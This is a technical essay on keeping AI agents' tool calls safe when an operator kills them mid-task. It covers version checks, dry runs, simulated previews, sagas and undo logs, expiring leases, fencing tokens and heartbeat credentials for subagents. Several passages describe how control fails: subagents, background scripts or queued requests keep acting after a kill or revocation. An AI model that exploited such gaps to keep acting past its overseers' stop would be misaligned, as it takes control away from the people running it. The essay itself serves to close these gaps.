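Suppose the agency's agent proposes at 10:00 to cancel hotel booking 512. The dry run shows that the booking is at version 7, unpaid and free to cancel. A clerk approves. At 10:20 the traveller pays 300 euros, and the hotel's system moves the booking to version 8. At 10:30 the agent sends the cancellation. The request is identical to the one the clerk approved, but it now cancels a paid booking.

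Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. To prevent it, the request should depend on the version shown in the preview, so that booking 512 is cancelled only if it is still at version 7. The hotel's server compares the versions and cancels the booking in a single step, or refuses if they differ. The server has to do the comparison itself, because if the harness looked up the version and then sent an ordinary cancellation, the payment could still arrive in between.

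The condition also helps if a hard kill leaves the cancellation in flight. The late request then either cancels the booking as the clerk approved or does nothing, and the deployer can accept both outcomes in advance. But the condition covers only what the version number tracks. If the traveller has emailed the agency to say that she wants to keep the room, but the booking is still at version 7, the cancellation goes through.

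Kubernetes supports this pattern by giving each object a resource version, which clients can use to tell when the object has changed (*API Concepts*). A dry run of an update returns the object with its current version. If the client includes that version in the real update, the server rejects the update if the object has changed since the dry run.

Terraform's check is weaker because it covers only Terraform's own records. The forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform numbers each snapshot of these records and stores the current number in the plan. When someone applies the plan, Terraform refuses if a newer snapshot exists. But if a colleague changes a server by hand through the provider's website, the records don't change until Terraform next refreshes them, so the number still matches. HashiCorp warns that changes made in the meantime can alter a plan's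 final effect, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it.

This problem can arise in many agent tasks. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 multi-step tasks from an existing set of simulated banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, one call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. The researchers judged this by hand from each task's correct sequence of calls, so the figure counts the tasks where the problem is possible and is weak evidence of how often it happens.

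They also tried to shorten the gap by combining a checking call and the call that depends on it into one tool, which removed the model's reasoning step between the two. In their tests, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A kill inside the combined tool is harmless if it comes before the second call starts, because checking changes nothing. However, only a condition that the provider enforces can close the gap completely, and a human approval step can stretch it from seconds to hours.

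Some actions have no version to check. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate web browsers, where a page can change after the agent picks a button but before it clicks. An ordinary click sends the website no record of which version of the page the agent saw. There is little research on the problem as a whole. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it.

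### Dry runs that have effects of their own

Some providers implement a dry run by performing the action and then undoing it. Oro's *Validating a Resource* describes an order management system in which the server processes the request inside a database transaction and then forces a rollback, which also stops any queued emails and other jobs. If a step deletes a file, the rollback cannot restore it, so the file is lost whether or not the agent is killed during the dry run.

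Kubernetes had the same difficulty with its admission controllers, some of which change things outside the object under review, such as a count of used quota. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server refuses a dry run unless every external controller involved has declared that it has no side effects during dry runs. This is a good rule for agent tools too, because an agent that gets a refusal knows that it has no preview.

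Smaller side effects are common. AWS bills dry runs of its encryption-key service like ordinary requests and counts them towards the same quota, so an agent that dry-runs every request could use up the quota it needs for the real work. `terraform plan` normally locks Terraform's records while it runs. With some storage services, that lock can outlast a killed process and block colleagues until someone removes it.

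The worst case is a dry run that actually makes the change. In Kubernetes, this happens when the request's `dryRun` parameter is empty or missing, and a model that writes its own requests could leave it out by mistake. It is safer to give the agent two separate tools, `preview_booking` and `make_booking`, and have the harness set the parameter.

### Previews from a language model

Where a provider offers no dry run, a language model can guess what a call would do. ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) used a model to imitate tools so that researchers could look for dangerous agent behaviour without connecting real tools. Later systems use simulation just before the agent acts. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has an agent try a task on simulated tools until a judging model rates the attempt a success, then passes the successful plan as guidance to an agent with real tools. This raised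 GPT-4o's overall score on one test of tool use from 76.9% to 84.6%.

The simulation improves the score but is still not a reliable preview. Gecko caught every argument of the wrong type or format, but only 63% to 71% of arguments that had the right form and the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool expects the stock symbol AAPL. The judging model also marked one in eight failed attempts as successful. The agent with the real tools can also depart from the plan, which is only guidance.

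Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how well models predict the effects of calls. They gave seven models the state before a call, the call itself and the tool's program code, and asked for the tool's reply and the resulting changes. They then ran the real code and compared. When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 97% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply for all seven when something did change. DeepSeek-V3.2's results were:

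| Changes caused by the call | Correct reply | Correct resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

In the first row, the simulated reply usually looked right but the predicted state was usually wrong. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on such previews, because the state is what remains after a kill. However, one wrong value made the whole state count as wrong, and some values, such as clock times, may have been impossible to predict. The models in the main test also answered without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. A small model the researchers trained for the job predicted states more accurately than all seven.

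Other measurements show better results, partly because the tasks are easier. In *SynthTools* (2025), a simulator's output matched that of real test tools in 151 of 161 calls, and most mismatches came from the order in which a tool ran its checks. That test compared replies, which DeepSeek-V3.2 also predicted much better than states. *MCP-Persona* (2026) replaces the model's guesses with simulated tools written as code. On 50 recorded interactions with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, the simulated tools reproduced the real service's specific error messages, while a simpler baseline gave generic ones.

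An agent may also make poor use of a preview. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) lets agents choose at each step between simulating an action and performing it, and finds that they fail to use the simulation to look ahead. A deployer who wants a preview before every risky call should have the harness require it. A simulated preview is better for blocking calls than for approving them, because a false alarm wastes some time but a false reassurance can cost the traveller 700 euros.

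There seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how often providers' dry runs match what the real calls do, but individual failures are documented. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes plans that list changes which never happen, because Terraform cannot know certain values until it applies the plan. Listing too many changes is safer than listing too few, but reviewers who see many false changes may stop reading closely. A deployer could measure how often dry runs match for its own tools by having the harness log each dry-run report next to the real call's result.

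## Reversible calls: undoing what has already taken effect

Staging and dry runs happen before the real action, but some actions, such as buying the last seat on a flight, cannot wait. For these, the tool designer needs a way to undo the effect afterwards. In the trip example, `reserve_flight` would come with a matching `cancel_flight`. After a hard kill, something other than the agent has to call `cancel_flight`.

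### Reversal and compensation

An action is reversible if undoing it restores the earlier state. If that is impossible, a compensation may still offset the action, as a refund offsets a charge. WSO2's *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?* sets a stricter standard for reversal, requiring the world to end up equivalent to one in which the operation never happened.

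The two standards differ when other people are working at the same time. Suppose an agent edits a shared file at 10:00, a colleague adds a page at 10:10, and an undo program restores the 9:59 version at 10:20. The undo brings back the earlier state but removes the colleague's page. Let a be the agent's action, u its undo, b the colleague's action and s the starting state. Restoring the earlier state means u(a(s)) = s, which is easy to test when nobody else is making changes. WSO2's standard requires u(b(a(s))) = b(s), so that the undo keeps the colleague's work.

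Four everyday cases show how far each kind of undo gets:

- **A deleted file** can come back exactly as it was if the tool moved it to a backup folder instead of erasing it. A program that looked for the file in the meantime will still have failed.
- **A refunded charge** is a compensation. The traveller gets the 700 euros back, but the bank statement shows two payments and the money was missing for a while.
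- **A cancelled meeting** is close to a reversal in the calendar software, which can remove the entry from everyone's diary. For the people invited it is a compensation, because they have received two messages and one of them may have moved a dentist's appointment.
- **A read email** has no undo. A second email can correct the first, but the reader still knows what it said.

For irreversible actions, WSO2 suggests treating small harms like compensable ones, for instance by giving the customer a credit. If the harm would be serious, it advises keeping agents away from the task or at least requiring human approval.

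### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed writing a long database transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that it would not delay shorter transactions. Each step commits on its own, so other users can work between steps and see their effects. The database system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run to amend the partial execution.

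If each step Tᵢ in a saga has a compensation Cᵢ, a saga that stops after step j runs the compensations in reverse order, so the full sequence is T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁. In the trip example, if the payment company declines the card after the agent has booked the flight and then the hotel, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight.

The compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Reverse order also helps if the undo itself stops halfway, because the trip only passes through states the deployer has already had to consider: a flight and a room, a flight alone, and no bookings. Cancelling the flight first would add a new state, a room with no flight. If a compensation costs money, the deployer has to accept that loss beforehand too. For example, if the airline keeps 50 euros of the fare, the trip ends with no bookings and a 50-euro loss.

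### What the undo needs after a hard kill

A database system can guarantee the outcome of a saga, but undo code inside an agent's harness, as in Atomix, stops when the agent does. Most undo code also runs only in response to an error message, and a hard kill produces none inside the harness.

An undo that works after a hard kill has to meet four requirements:

1. Someone or something records how to undo the action before the action happens.
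2. The record is stored outside the agent.
3. A separate process runs the undo.
4. The undo is safe to repeat.

The order of recording matters because a kill can fall between the record and the action. For the flight, the possibilities are:

| When the kill falls | Undo recorded after booking | Undo recorded before booking |
|---|---|---|
| Before both steps | No seat, no record | No seat, no record |
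| Between the two steps | A seat that nobody knows to cancel | A record for a seat that nobody bought |
| After both steps | A seat and a record | A seat and a record |

Recording the undo before booking the seat prevents a hard kill from leaving the agency owing 400 euros for a seat missing from its own records. The worst result is then an unnecessary attempt to cancel a booking that doesn't exist.

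Restate, whose software lets programs recover from crashes, uses the safer order in its example of a travel-booking agent. Each tool adds its cancellation to a list before making the booking. The cancellation uses a booking ID that existed before the call. If it depended on the airline's confirmation number, a kill before the reply arrived would leave the record incomplete. However, the example runs the cancellations when a tool reports a final error, and software of this kind normally resumes interrupted work. An operator who has killed the agent on purpose would therefore need to tell the service to undo the trip instead of finishing it.

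An undo can also reach the provider before the request it is meant to cancel. Suppose the operator kills the agent just after it sends a request to book a flight. The undo process sends a cancellation, the airline finds no such booking, and the process marks the job as done. Two seconds later the delayed request arrives and the airline sells the seat. To prevent this, the airline could record the cancelled ID and refuse any later booking that uses it. Otherwise the undo process has to check again after the longest plausible delay.

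The undo process may also not know whether a request took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 business workflows in which a provider carried out a change but the reply was lost. One method kept a local journal of attempted changes but could not query the provider and had no registered undo actions. Among trials that the agent could complete without a fault, this method recovered in 43.9%, compared with 42.8% for retrying. It produced duplicate effects in 51.7% of all trials, compared with 53.3% for retrying. The two language models were small and the agents kept running, so these results are weak evidence about hard kills. Still, the local journal barely improved on retrying, so an undo process needs permission to look up bookings as well as cancel them.

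The undo process should also have its own login. An operator who kills a misbehaving agent will probably revoke the agent's credentials too, and an undo process that shares them would stop working just when the agency needs it. For the same reason, the agent should be able to add entries to the undo record but not change or delete them.

The undo process then has to detect that the agent has stopped. An operator can signal this directly, but after a power cut the process may have to undo any task that the agent has not marked as finished by a deadline. An agent that is only slow could still be making bookings while the undo process cancels them. The process should therefore cut off the agent's access before undoing anything, which also stops any background script that uses the same credentials from making new calls.

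*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also places the decision to roll back in a control layer outside the agent. That layer can intervene in six ways, including rolling back, pausing the agent and escalating to a person.

Finally, the undo process can crash after refunding the traveller but before recording the refund, and it will try again when it restarts. Repeating "cancel booking 512" is normally safe, but repeating "send this customer 700 euros" pays them twice. The refund should name the original charge so that the payment company can refuse to refund it twice. Restate gives similar advice and adds that a compensation should handle the case where the thing it was meant to remove no longer exists.

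### How agent systems undo their actions

Few agent systems have any of these mechanisms. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for their survey of agents with persistent state, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". Systems that offer an undo differ mainly in where the undo comes from and how they handle actions that have no undo.

#### GoEX: pairing actions with undos

In *GoEX*, an early design, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so an agent could act first if the user could undo the result. GoEX pairs each action with an undo, which a developer can supply or a language model can propose. It then records whether each proposed undo worked, on the principle that the model is allowed to be wrong about a given call at most once. Even one mistake could do serious harm if the call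 changes a customer database.

A tool's name is not always enough to identify its undo. Patil and colleagues point out that `delete_slack_message` does not fully specify how to reverse `send_slack_message`, because the delete call may take the number of messages to delete as an argument. An undo record therefore has to include the arguments as well as the tool's name.

For databases, GoEX can either commit the change at once and keep a reverse operation ready, or leave the transaction open until the user approves. Committing at once lets other users keep working, but relies on the model to write the reverse operation correctly. Leaving the transaction open is a form of staging, and only this option is safe by default after a hard kill. Patil and colleagues described a design and published the code, but did not report how often the undos worked.

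#### STRATUS: a separate undo agent

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud services. It has separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, fixing it and undoing failed fixes. Before each attempt, the fixing agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted sum:

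μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here A is the set of active alerts, V is the set of broken service agreements, and L is the set of unhealthy machines. If μ has not risen, the change stays; otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The undo agent works through a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. It does not use a language model to decide what to reverse. In one example, the fixing agent deletes a running program and then changes the same service's settings twice, saving the old state each time. The undo agent restores the settings from before the second change, then those from before the first. Restoring them in the opposite order would leave the first change in place.

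STRATUS rejects any command it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Recovery depends largely on this rule, because the undo agent can restore the earlier state only if the commands it receives are reversible.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 simulated cloud faults, using GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired |
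|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts, each starting from the last one's result | 3 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts, with an undo after each failure | 9 of 13 |

The sample is small and the model is old, but the gap is large, and it suggests that failed repairs leave a system harder to fix. The test did not include hard kills. The severity rule compares only the start and end of an attempt, so it misses harm partway through that a hard kill would leave in place. In one of the paper's examples, the agent upgrades a service by reducing it to zero running copies, changing it and starting three copies again. Severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11. If the kill comes after the first command, the service stays down until someone undoes that command.

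The limit of 20 commands at least bounds how much there is to undo. To undo those commands after a hard kill, a deployer would need to keep the stack on disk and run the undo agent as a separate process. Platforms such as Kubernetes would help because they work to match whatever state an authorised program requests. The undo agent has to submit the old description, and Kubernetes then makes most of the changes needed to restore that state.

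#### Robust Agent Compensation: undoing from a log

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds an undo log to existing agent software. RAC writes a pending entry before each tool call and afterwards updates it to show whether the call completed or failed. If a call fails, a recovery manager retries it or looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, the manager reads the log and runs the compensations in reverse order.

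RAC looks for each compensation in the developer's settings, then in the tool's own description, and finally queries a language model. Perera and colleagues propose that the tool's description carry a Model Context Protocol label naming the matching undo tool. The provider then has to specify the pair only once, and every agent that uses the tool can find it.

Perera and colleagues wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAC succeeded in eight of the nine runs. An ordinary agent succeeded in none, and one given instructions for recovering from failures succeeded in three. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the compensations, succeeded in four, though Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code before testing it.

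In the hardest task, which is also the closest to the trip, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Three runs are too few to explain the difference, but RAC relied on a language model to identify the compensations in the main tests, which is a good reason for a deployer to register them in advance.

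Leaving the whole recovery to a model can fail badly. Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on tokens and planning rounds for a task with a permanent machine breakdown. SagaLLM performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before giving up.

RAC's log meets the first requirement only partly. The pending entry exists before the call, but the details needed for the undo, such as a flight's confirmation number, may come from the reply. If the agent were killed in mid-call, the log would show that it had tried to book a flight but would not identify the booking to cancel. The recovery manager can run as a separate service with the log in an external database, but it still needs a signal that the agent has died. The tests injected failures into tools while the agent kept running, so they did not cover a killed agent.

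A more serious weakness is that RAC assumes a tool has no side effects when it finds no compensation for that tool. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless operations such as printing text would not cause errors. Sending an email has no compensation either, so RAC would also treat it as harmless. STRATUS's rule of rejecting actions that have no undo is safer. A deployer could still allow harmless operations by listing the tools known to be harmless and blocking any other tool without an undo.

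#### POLAR: finding the way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check for an undo before each call that changes something. People who know the tools first write down how each action can be reversed and give the entry a weight w between 0 and 1 for their confidence in it. POLAR sorts the entries into five levels:

| What is known about the action | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse exists | w |
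| An inverse exists under a condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A compensation exists, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

POLAR works out a sequence of undo steps and gives the sequence the lowest score of any step. In the tests it blocked any call that scored below 0.80. Suppose the agency's staff give the flight cancellation a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 for the fee. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, so the agent may book the flight. With a loss of 0.3, the score falls to 0.665 and POLAR blocks the booking.

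Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three domains. Task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models often did worse with POLAR, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, so they show the effect of blocking useful calls but not how much harm POLAR prevented.

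The undo sequence is the part of POLAR that helps with hard kills. POLAR produces it before the call, so a deployer could save it to the undo record at that point, and a separate process could run it later without a language model. Kang and colleagues caution that the sequence is a hypothesis about recovery and may fail. The conditions it depends on can also change before it runs. If the hotel allows free cancellation until midnight, the agent is killed at 23:50, and the undo process starts at 00:10, cancelling the room will cost 300 euros.

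### When an undo does harm

Even a technically perfect undo can cause damage if other people have already relied on the result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that finds a time when three people are free, sends them invitations, and then discovers that the calendar data was out of date. The assistant can easily go back and search for a new time, but the invitations for the old one are still in people's calendars.

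DART is a recovery system that decides whether such a step back is still valid. It identifies the part of the task that failed and looks for a saved point within that part. Its two main tests are whether any completed later step has used the output and whether the rollback would go back past an effect that the rules do not allow it to undo. If either test rules out every saved point, DART blocks the local rollback and reruns the whole task.

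Yang and colleagues examined 47 recovery attempts. DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, seven because of disallowed effects and five because later steps depended on the result. Their audit found no unsafe rollback among the 35 and no needless block among the 12. When they switched off the dependency test in the scheduling tasks, the system allowed a rollback that invalidated a finished schedule. The results are good for a small sample, but they depend on people describing in advance what each part of the task reads, produces and may undo.

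After a hard kill, the task can't be rerun, so a person should handle any undo that is blocked. Undoing the whole task in reverse order would avoid some of DART's conflicts, because it removes the later steps first. The remaining conflicts involve people outside the task. For example, the traveller may have read the confirmation email and bought theatre tickets, which the agency would not have in its logs.

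A version check, like the one for previews, catches some of these cases. Before restoring a file, the undo process can check that it hasn't changed since the agent left it. If a colleague has edited it, the process can pass it to a person instead. The same check protects against a weakness in STRATUS, which assumes that only one of its agents is changing the system at a time.

The undo process also needs a cutoff after which it no longer cancels the trip. Suppose the operator kills the agent after it sends the confirmation email but before it marks the trip as finished. The undo process then finds an unfinished task and cancels a trip that the traveller believes is booked. To avoid this, the agency can record, just before the email goes out, that the trip must not be cancelled. A kill after that point leaves a paid trip and possibly an unsent email. The process should then check whether the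 email went out and, if the check is inconclusive, ask a clerk to contact the traveller.

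## Leases: permissions and changes that end unless renewed

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over some property for a set time. (This is Cary Gray, not the Jim Gray who wrote about transactions.) The holder can renew the lease before it runs out. If an operator kills the agent, the renewals stop and the rights end on schedule, even if nobody notices the kill. An undo process, by contrast, has to detect that the agent has died before it can act.

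Staging also protects against an unnoticed kill, but only because the staged change has not taken effect yet. A lease can cover a change that has already taken effect, such as an airline taking a seat off sale.

Gray and Cheriton designed leases for workstations that keep local copies of shared files. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, nobody can change the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to end and then allows the change, so the crash only delays other users. In their model, ten-second leases put 4.5% more load on the server than leases that never expired.

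### How long a permission outlives the agent

Suppose the payment company gives the travel agency's agent permission to charge cards for 60 seconds, and the harness renews it every 20 seconds, resetting the time left to 60 seconds. The permission then lasts another 60 seconds if the kill comes just after a renewal, and 40 seconds if it comes just before the next one. In general, a lease with term L and renewal interval r remains in force for between L − r and L after the kill.

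Clock error matters when one machine sets the expiry time and another checks it. If the checking machine's clock is five seconds behind the other's, the permission lasts five seconds too long. If its clock is ahead, the permission ends early, and an airline could release a seat that a running agent still needs.

The payment company cannot distinguish a killed agent from one that has lost its network connection, so the same numbers describe the cost to wanted work. If the harness retries failed renewals quickly, a living agent keeps its permission through any outage shorter than 40 seconds and loses it in any outage longer than 60. A shorter lease reduces the exposure after a kill but makes it more likely that a brief fault will stop a healthy agent:

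| Lease term | Renewal interval | Time left after a kill, or outage that ends wanted work | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 10–15 seconds | 720 |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 40–60 seconds | 180 |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 40–60 minutes | 3 |

Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that even a 60-second window can let through about 6,000 unauthorised calls. A killed agent makes no calls, but a background script with the same credential could still make them.

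*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) limits a lease by the number of protected actions instead of by time. A count alone is not enough for hard kills. A killed agent stops taking the actions that would use up the count, so its permission would stay valid for any script or thief that still had the credential. In the paper's design, a deployer can set both limits, so that the time limit ends the permission and the count limits the damage before then.

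### Credentials, reservations and changes that revert

What a lease leaves behind depends on what expires:

| What expires | Example | After expiry |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | A token for charging cards | The holder can make no new charges, but earlier ones stand |
| A reservation or lock | A seat held for 20 minutes | The seat goes back on sale |
| An unconfirmed change | A new router setting | The router returns to the old setting |

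Reservations suit the trip example. If `reserve_flight` placed a 20-minute hold instead of buying the seat, a kill after that call would cost the agency nothing. The airline would be unable to sell the seat to anyone else for at most 20 minutes. It should check the expiry time whenever another customer asks for the seat, rather than rely on a separate clean-up program that could crash and leave expired holds in place.

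When a lock on a shared file expires, other programs can use the file again, but they may find it half-written. The agent should therefore stage its edits even when it holds a lock.

Network engineers have long used changes that undo themselves after a set time, because a wrong router setting can cut off the connection they need to correct it. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that the command `commit confirmed` applies the new configuration at once, but the router restores the old one unless someone confirms the change within 10 minutes. This meets most of the requirements for an undo after a hard kill, since the router stores the old configuration outside the agent and runs the rollback itself.

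The rollback may come before the timer expires. The standard for NETCONF, a protocol that programs use to configure network equipment, requires the device to restore the old configuration if the session that made the change ends before confirmation (quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*). Kent, in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, points out an exception for changes that the client has marked as persistent. These outlive the session, and only the timer or an explicit cancellation reverses them, so an agent tool should normally avoid that option.

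The harness should also set the deadline itself. Juniper accepts any value up to 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years, and a client can postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating the request. A malfunctioning agent could therefore keep an unconfirmed change in place for as long as it ran. As with staging, the confirmation should come from a person or a separate test, because a kill after confirmation leaves the change in place permanently.

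The rollback timer can also undo a good change if nobody confirms it. In a mailing-list thread, *junos config commit question*, an engineer describes using `commit confirmed 5` with an egg timer set to three minutes, because they would otherwise forget to confirm and lose the change.

With any tool of this kind, the new setting is live until the deadline, so the deployer has to accept that interim state as well as the restored one. A deployer might tolerate a slow connection for ten minutes but not an open firewall. Like any undo that restores an old copy, the rollback can also remove edits a colleague made after the change.

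### Requests that arrive after the lease has ended

A request that an agent sends while its lease is valid can reach the provider after the lease has ended. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lease on a file and then freezes before writing to it. The lease expires, a second program takes the lease and writes its own version, and the first program then resumes and overwrites it. Network delays can also make a write arrive too late, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late. Checking the lease just before writing does not prevent late writes, because the program can freeze between the check and the write.

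His solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lease service grants a lease. Each program includes its number in every write, and the storage server records the highest number it has processed. If the first program gets 33 and the second gets 34, the server rejects the late write marked 33 once it has processed one marked 34. etcd, a storage system that offers leases, includes two small programs that demonstrate the fault and its fix.

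After a hard kill, there may be no second program. If nobody takes a new lease, the server never sees 34 and accepts the dead agent's late write. The designer can close this gap in two ways. The lease service can send the server a higher minimum number as soon as the lease ends, or the server can compare the lease's expiry time with its own clock when it makes the change. A request that arrives before the lease ends still takes effect. (A late request that duplicates an earlier one needs idempotent calls.)

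The check has to happen when the provider makes the change, which may be well after it receives the request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a message in a provider's queue and made a reservation. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker program can still turn the reservation into a real effect.

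Zhu and Wang tested this case in a simulation without real providers. The late effect occurred in all three runs that relied on cancelling the task or revoking its authority. In both runs that also added a fence at the provider, the provider rejected it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found a related gap in popular agent frameworks, where effects can occur after a run times out or an operator cancels it.

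In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an approval service issues a single-use reservation that covers one exact action and expires. The provider checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as it writes the change. If a dead agent's request arrives after the reservation has expired, the provider makes no change.

This also catches withdrawn approvals that version checks miss. An owner can withdraw approval for a software release without changing the software, so its version number still matches. Santos-Grueiro had coding agents publish releases after the owner had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only the version accepted all twelve releases to the live system, while a service with this protection accepted none. The protection added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. However, if the service is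 slow or unavailable, a reservation can expire unused, which blocks an action the owner still wants.

### Expiring credentials for agents

Leases are still uncommon in research on agents. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works in their survey dealt with what an agent is allowed to do. Many of the mechanisms grant or check permissions, but almost none let them expire.

Recent proposals set the length of a lease according to the permission it grants. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives each permission a weight w and caps its lease at L/w. If L is 60 minutes, an agent may hold a read permission, with a weight of one, for up to 60 minutes and a write permission, with a weight of three, for up to 20. The issuer withdraws the permission when the lease ends, without needing the agent to cooperate.

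Twenty minutes is still a long time if the agent has started subagents, which are agents that each do part of the task. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) makes their access depend on short messages from the parent agent, called heartbeats. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current interval. A subagent attaches the latest heartbeat to each tool call, and the provider refuses the call if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old. The provider needs only the parent's public key and a clock to check the heartbeat, so this works even if the provider has lost contact with the deployer.

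The longest time W that a subagent can keep working after its parent dies is:

W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

Here W_max is the maximum heartbeat age (30 seconds), Δh is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the clock error. The extra interval appears because the provider counts age in whole intervals. A heartbeat from the start of interval 0 stays valid until the end of interval 3, 40 seconds later. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. When the provider's clock was 30 seconds behind, the measured time rose to 70 seconds.

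One experiment killed the parent of five GPT-4o-mini subagents. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the subagents made 175 more tool calls in the next 44.7 seconds, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats set to a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. This direct evidence about hard kills shows that heartbeats shorten the exposure but don't remove it. The subagents made about four calls a second, so the 40-second setting could let through about 160, each of which still needs to be safe on its own.

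Deochake also simulated how often the scheme blocks legitimate work. When the network lost 10% of heartbeats at random, providers wrongly refused 0.15% of calls with the 30-second age limit and 1.11% with a 10-second limit. In a complete outage, every subagent loses access after about 40 seconds. Deochake suggests that the parent could sign some heartbeats in advance to cover such gaps, but those stored heartbeats would also keep subagents running longer after a kill.

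### When something else keeps renewing

A lease fails as a safeguard if another process keeps renewing it after the agent dies. A harness might start a separate helper program for renewals, and that helper would survive a SIGKILL sent to the harness, so the renewal code should run inside the process that the operator would kill. An automatic restart can cause the same problem, since the new copy of the agent may resume the renewals.

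A subagent that can renew its own lease can outlive its parent indefinitely. One protection is to make every subagent's lease end no later than its parent's. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar rule to permissions, which a parent can pass on unchanged or narrowed but never widened. Heartbeats enforce a subagent's dependence on its parent cryptographically, because the subagent does not have the key to sign one. When Deochake killed the top agent in a test with 49 agents on four levels, the other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds.

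The issuer should also set a maximum total lifetime that no renewal can extend. If booking a trip normally takes ten minutes, the issuer could refuse renewals after an hour. This limits the damage from a forgotten helper or a stuck agent, since a renewal shows only that a process is running.

Some background jobs should keep running after an agent dies. Zhu and Wang consider a worker program that serves two independent customers. If one customer's agent dies, stopping the worker would also interrupt the other customer's jobs, but leaving it running could let the dead agent's work continue under the other customer's permission. They propose recording which permission allows each job, stopping the jobs that depend on the dead agent, and letting a job continue only if another current permission covers it.

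### What an expired credential leaves behind

If an operator kills the travel agent after it has bought the flight and the hotel room, its credentials expire within a minute, but the agency still owes 700 euros. Expiry prevents new effects but doesn't reverse earlier ones, so the purchases still need staging, a hold or an undo.

Expiry can also leave a running agent's task half-finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may remain valid after its task is complete or expire partway through it. If the token expires after the agent books the flight but before it books the hotel, the result is the same as if the agent had been killed at that point. Deployers who have already made every stopping point acceptable need to do nothing more. For others, short leases make these half-finished states more common.

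Asking a person to approve each renewal would be a poor remedy. According to the same paper, frequent requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad, lasting approvals, which defeats the purpose of the lease.

### When the expiry does the damage

An expiring lease can cause harm when other people depend on what it covers. This happened at AWS in October 2025, though no AI agent was involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company's DynamoDB database returned errors in one region for almost three hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the system managing AWS's physical servers kept a lease for each one and stored the results of its regular status checks in DynamoDB. When the system could not reach the database, the leases timed out and it began marking servers as unavailable. Customers who tried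 to start new virtual machines got errors reporting insufficient capacity.

heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that even after the database was restored, the backlog of pending leases was so large that new requests timed out too. Restoring every lease took about three more hours and required restarts of the management system.

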